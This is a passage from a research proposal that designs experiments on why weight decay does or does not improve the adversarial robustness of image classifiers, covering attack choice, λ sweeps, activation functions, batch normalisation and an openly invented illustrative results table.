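*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns that other researchers quickly show that most papers proposing defences are incorrect. A study of weight decay runs the same risk, even if it isn't meant to produce a defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) recommends using the strongest known attacks, treating FGSM only as a first test, and not relying on MNIST alone. It also asks researchers to release their code, which was missing for seven of the ten defences it examined.

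The proposed study would use AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy at several budgets, and a minimum-norm attack such as FAB or Carlini-Wagner to estimate input margins. The budgets should increase until accuracy reaches zero. Galloway and colleagues recommend sweeping the full range, which prevents a poorly chosen budget from hiding a difference between networks. Carlini and colleagues also recommend using both targeted and untargeted attacks, according to the summary in *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019).

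The attack's failure rate is most likely to differ between the two ends of the λ sweep. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) lists vanishing gradients among the causes of failed evaluations, and these are more likely at small λ, where logits are large. Dividing each network's logits by a constant, chosen so that all the networks have the same median score gap, would reduce this problem without changing any prediction. Researchers should also vary the step size and restart the attack from many points, because Mosbach and colleagues found images for which only a few of 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs is not a sufficient check, since one such attack left 54.1% accuracy on their MNIST network with logit squeezing, while the strongest version of PGD left 5.0%.

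Each depth needs its own sweep of λ, because the same λ controls the logits less in a deeper network. Nine values per depth, zero and eight others spaced about fivefold apart, would cover a wide range. The learning rate and optimiser should stay the same, so that a given λ shrinks the weights by the same fraction per step.

Each setting needs several runs with different random seeds because single runs can differ by several points. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points of robust accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two settings with n runs each is 3√(2/n), which is 4.2 points for single runs and 1.9 points for five. Five runs would just be enough to detect a difference of 4 points. With five depths, nine values of λ and five seeds, the basic sweep requires training 225 networks, which is realistic for small images.

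To test for underfitting, researchers could save each network throughout training and compare checkpoints with the same clean accuracy. The control would be a network trained without weight decay and stopped early at that accuracy. Researchers should also report results at the end of training, because matching on clean accuracy would hide any effect that weight decay has on margins by changing that accuracy.

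### Deep linear networks

Without activation functions, a network stays linear however many layers it has. Researchers could train fully connected networks of this kind with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers on a task that suits a linear classifier, such as separating two MNIST digits. The exact input margin is |s(x)|/‖w‖, where w is the product of the weight matrices, so researchers can calculate it without an attack. Running the attacks as well and comparing their estimates with the exact margins would show how accurate the attacks are before researchers rely on them for non-linear networks.

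If the benefit at the best λ stays the same from 1 to 16 layers, depth alone isn't the problem. If it stays the same only with a separate λ for each depth, this would support a weaker version of the logit-scale explanation, in which weight decay fails in deep networks because people use the wrong strength. If it shrinks even at the best λ, the cause must lie in how gradient descent trains many layers, since these networks are linear. The sweep should use finer steps near the λ at which all the weights collapse to zero.

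Theory gives some reason to expect weight decay to help. For signal reconstruction with test noise of standard deviation σ, *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* shows that weight decay can bring the error close to σ√s, where s is the number of dimensions the signals occupy. Without it, the error can be close to σ√d, where d is the full number of dimensions. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, the second value is ten times the first.

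Using linear networks doesn't remove every other influence on robustness. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) showed that, in linear models under adversarial training, both the optimiser and the architecture can affect robustness by influencing which solutions training favours. The layers should therefore have the same form at every depth.

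### A leaky ReLU at fixed depth

A leaky ReLU returns x for positive inputs and kx for negative ones. It is linear at k = 1 and an ordinary ReLU at k = 0, so lowering k from 1 to 0 makes a network more non-linear without adding layers. The logits still follow the a^L rule, because scaling a leaky ReLU's input by a positive factor a scales its output by a.

If non-linearity near the data is the cause, the benefit of weight decay should shrink as k approaches 0, and R should rise. If the benefit is the same at every k, non-linearity can't explain the failure at that depth.

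The initial weights need to be rescaled for each k, because a leaky ReLU passes on more of the signal as k rises. For inputs spread evenly around zero, it passes on (1 + k²)/2 of the mean square, a fraction that doubles between k = 0 and k = 1. Over 16 layers, the root-mean-square signal would become 256 times larger in the linear network (k = 1) than in the ReLU network (k = 0), so the experiment would change the logit scale along with the non-linearity. Multiplying each layer's initial weights by √(2/(1 + k²)) removes this difference at the start of training. Networks with k near 1 also can't learn CIFAR-10 well, so the full range of k is practical only on easier tasks where all the networks can reach the same clean accuracy.

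Two papers have tested related changes. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) varied k in adversarially trained networks and linked |1 − k|, an approximate measure of curvature, to the gap between robust training and test accuracy. *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) is more relevant here because it studied networks with ordinary training. These networks were more robust to a weak attack when their units gave positive outputs for negative inputs. For a leaky ReLU this means a negative k, which bends the function more than an ordinary ReLU does. The non-linearity explanation predicts the opposite result, but bends can also make a weak attack fail, so the result needs to be tested with a stronger attack.

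### Fixing the logit scale while λ varies

Researchers could separate the effect of the logit scale from that of λ by adjusting the temperature τ throughout training so that the median score gap divided by τ stays at a chosen value c. For example, if the gap is 12 and c is 4, τ is 3. They would first sweep λ with c fixed, then sweep c with λ fixed. If weight decay works only through the logit scale, margins should stay the same in the first sweep and widen at smaller c in the second.

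Changing τ also changes the size of each training step. Xuan and colleagues point out that the gradient contains a factor of 1/τ, so a higher temperature acts partly like a lower learning rate. Multiplying the loss by τ cancels this factor, and is better than raising the learning rate, which would also strengthen weight decay. Step size doesn't fully explain the effect of temperature, however. When Xuan and colleagues trained networks at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 50 with two learning rates, the lower rate brought their convergence speeds closer together, but the network trained at τ = 50 still had the lowest test error.

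If a ReLU network without biases is trained at a fixed logit scale, its loss no longer depends on the overall size of its weights. Weight decay can then change the effective learning rate, as it does with batch normalisation. If λ still affects margins, researchers should repeat the sweep at other learning rates before rejecting the logit-scale explanation.

Experiments that raised the temperature or penalised the logits have already covered part of the sweep over c, but gradient masking made many of their results unreliable. Sweeping λ at a fixed logit scale appears to be new.

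### With and without batch normalisation

This experiment would train the same network with and without batch normalisation and sweep the weight decay coefficient λ in both versions. It would compare how much weight decay improves robust accuracy in each version, rather than the robust accuracies themselves, because normalisation can reduce robustness whatever λ is. If normalisation is what stops weight decay from working, weight decay should clearly improve robustness at every depth in the version without normalisation.

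The networks must be shallow enough for both versions to train, which meant at most 13 layers in the VGG comparison by Galloway and colleagues. Weight decay still helped in their partly normalised MNIST network, which counts against the simplest form of the explanation.

A third version would show how weight decay acts in the normalised network. After every step, researchers would reset the weights feeding each normalised unit to a fixed length, so that λ could no longer change their effective learning rate. Weight decay would still act on the final layer and on the normalisation parameters, γ and β. If λ then stopped affecting margins, its earlier effect must have come from changing the effective learning rate.

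Other normalisation methods may behave similarly. *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) tested several that also cancel the effect of the weights' size, and the weights again kept growing without weight decay. The paper reports adversarial vulnerability with all of these methods, and weight decay raised accuracy only a little in its robustness tests.

### Weight decay and a slope penalty at the same slope

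If weight decay and an input-gradient penalty produce the same slope at the data but different input margins, something other than the slope must explain the difference. For each weight-decay strength λ, researchers would rescale both networks to the same median score gap and adjust the penalty's strength μ until their average slopes matched. Weight decay usually leaves the slope steep, so matching it would probably require a much weaker penalty than the ones that make networks robust.

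If the margins are also equal, weight decay fails because it doesn't lower the slope enough, as the explanation based on loose layer norms predicts. If the network with weight decay has narrower margins, its score must bend more between the data and the boundary, and R should be higher.

Matching the average slope is not enough, because two networks with the same average could have very different shares of steep images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the L1 norm of the loss gradient in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 12 on images that survived a PGD attack and 87 on those that didn't. Researchers should therefore match the whole distribution of slopes as closely as possible, though they may be unable to match clean accuracy at the same time. Increasing the weight of the slope penalty in a Swin transformer from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered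 clean accuracy by about 1.5. Plotting margin against slope for networks with similar clean accuracy would be more informative than comparing a single matched pair.

### ReLU and smooth activations

The last manipulation replaces ReLU with a smooth function and sweeps λ for both. GELU and SiLU made a large difference to the slope penalty, but they also differ from ReLU for negative inputs, which may affect robustness. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) avoids this problem with a function called SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and

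x − (1/α) · ln(αx + 1)

for positive ones. A larger α makes it more like ReLU. Under adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 40.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.4%. GELU gave adversarial training a much smaller gain, so the effect may depend on the function or the training recipe.

SmoothReLU could give weight decay a way to reduce non-linearity that it doesn't have with ReLU. Multiplying SmoothReLU's input by a positive number a gives the same result as replacing α with aα and multiplying the output by a. If weight decay halves a unit's input, the unit behaves like one with half the α and bends more gradually. In a ReLU network, the kink stays as sharp however small the weights become. If non-linearity limits how much weight decay improves robustness, the improvement should be larger with SmoothReLU, especially without batch normalisation, which would restore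 the size of the input.

*Smooth Adversarial Training* lets each layer learn its own α, starting from a large value such as 400. The proposed study should fix α instead, because a network could cancel the effect of weight decay by learning to increase α. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a similar precaution, keeping batch normalisation in test-time mode throughout training so that changes in batch statistics didn't affect their comparison.

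### An invented result

The next table uses invented numbers to show how to apply the predictions. They are for CIFAR-10 networks without batch normalisation, all compared at the same clean accuracy. Distances are medians in the L2 norm, and R is the ratio of the two medians.

| Network (invented data) | λ | Estimated distance | Input margin | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, ReLU | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
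| 4 layers, ReLU | best | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| 16 layers, ReLU | 0 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| 16 layers, ReLU | best | 0.65 | 0.13 | 5.0 |
| 16 layers, leaky ReLU, k = 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 16 layers, leaky ReLU, k = 0.5 | best | 0.46 | 0.23 | 2.0 |

In this example, weight decay widens the input margin by 50% in the 4-layer network but by only 8% in the 16-layer ReLU network. Batch normalisation can't explain the difference, because none of the networks has it. Depth alone can't explain it either, because the leaky network also has 16 layers and its margin widens by 53%.

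The estimated distance in the 16-layer ReLU network rises by 81%, so weight decay has lowered the slope relative to the score. This counts against loose layer norms as the explanation. But R rises from 3 to 5, so the score now falls even faster on the way to the boundary than the slope at the image implies. This and the gain in the leaky network support the explanation based on non-linearity near the data.

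The table doesn't test the logit scale. If the best λ still gave the 4-layer network a margin of 0.30 with the logit scale fixed, the scale would be an unlikely explanation, provided the result held at other learning rates. If an early-stopped 4-layer network without weight decay had a margin of 0.21 at the same clean accuracy, underfitting would explain little of the gain. The parameter-space margin would remain a possible explanation, because changing k also changes which network fits the data with the smallest weights.

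Results on real data may well differ. Ordinary networks trained with weight decay still have steep slopes at the data, so the estimated distance might hardly rise. That would point to loose layer norms instead.

### Outcomes that would stay ambiguous

Two causes can hide each other. Take the earlier example of an image whose score starts at 1 and falls along a quadratic curve. With a steeper slope added for comparison, the score reaches zero at these distances:

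| | Curvature 10 | Curvature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 10 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| Slope 0.1 | 0.44 | 3.58 |

In the steep and strongly curved case, reducing the curvature a hundredfold widens the margin by only 5%. Once the slope has fallen to 0.1, the same reduction makes the margin eight times wider. The leaky ReLU and smooth activation experiments should therefore include a version with a slope penalty. Without one, a lack of benefit could mean either that bends are unimportant or that the slope is still too steep for them to matter.

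The effects of batch normalisation and the logit scale are also hard to separate. Normalisation weakens the link between the weights and the logits, so both explanations would fit if removing it made weight decay improve robustness again. Fixing the logit scale in the networks without normalisation would help separate them. If weight decay still improved robustness, normalisation must have been blocking an effect that doesn't depend on the logit scale. If it didn't, normalisation may matter only because it stops weight decay from controlling the logits.

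Matching networks on clean accuracy can also confound weight decay with training length. A network with strong weight decay may need more training to reach the chosen accuracy, and longer training can itself change robustness. If weight decay appears to help at matched accuracy but not after the same number of epochs, the experiment can't separate its effect from that of longer training.

The parameter-space margin may be the hardest explanation to test, because its theorems describe very long training or very weak weight decay, while training in practice stops much earlier. If a trained network had a much smaller input margin than the best known network, that would fit the explanation, but incomplete training could also cause the gap. The result might also depend on the optimiser, since Vardi and colleagues leave open whether some other training method would favour robust networks.
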